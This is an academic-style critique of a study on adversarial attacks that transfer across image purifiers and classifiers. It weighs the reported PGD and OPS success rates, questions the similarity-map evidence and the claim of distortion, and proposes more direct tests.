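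That supports the claim that the purifiers share a weakness, but it doesn't show that an attacker could break a private system with an unknown classifier, because the attack would also have to transfer between classifiers. In the same study, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 fooled three other ordinary classifiers on only 2.8% of images on average. The attack on purifiers still needs to be tested on systems where both the purifier and the classifier differ from the attacker's. The result is most worrying for anyone who puts a purifier in front of a public classifier, or who switches randomly between purifiers to confuse attackers, since one image can work against many purifiers.

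Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, transferred PGD succeeded on 5.8% of images on average, while white-box PGD succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0%. The classifiers share some weaknesses, but most of the attacks failed to transfer. The paper's subtitle, which says that one breach exposes the family, is therefore too strong for adversarially trained classifiers.

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure shared weakness directly. For each purifier, they marked every pixel value as +1 if the output stayed sensitive to small random changes, −1 if it always shifted in the same direction, and 0 if it barely changed. The cosine similarity between these maps was positive for every pair of purifiers. However, a positive value is weak evidence. If two unrelated maps each have +1 at a random 80% of positions and −1 at the rest, their expected cosine is

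$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 - 2(0.8)(0.2) = 0.36$$

The maps show where a purifier is sensitive but not which direction of change would cause a misclassification, so the attack results are better evidence.

### Success through distortion

Wang and colleagues base their warning about distortion at 16/255 on the drop in attack success under stricter tests. OPS, the strongest transfer attack they ran from an ordinary ResNet-50, succeeded on an average of 71.9% of images against other ordinary classifiers at that budget. Its success rate was 14.3% at 4/255, and 11.7% at 16/255 when it had to make the classifier output a chosen class.

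These drops are consistent with distortion but don't prove it. A smaller budget also weakens an attack that follows a shared direction, and producing a chosen class is harder for any attack. Plain PGD from the same surrogate succeeded on only 6.2% of images at 16/255, so a perturbation of that size isn't enough by itself. Swapping the perturbations between images would be a more direct test. If a perturbation made for one image does nearly as much harm to another, the attack is mostly causing general damage.

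The warning applies to claims that two models share a weakness. The target still isn't robust on a picture at a given budget if it misclassifies a version distorted within that budget, as long as a person would still recognise what the distorted version shows.
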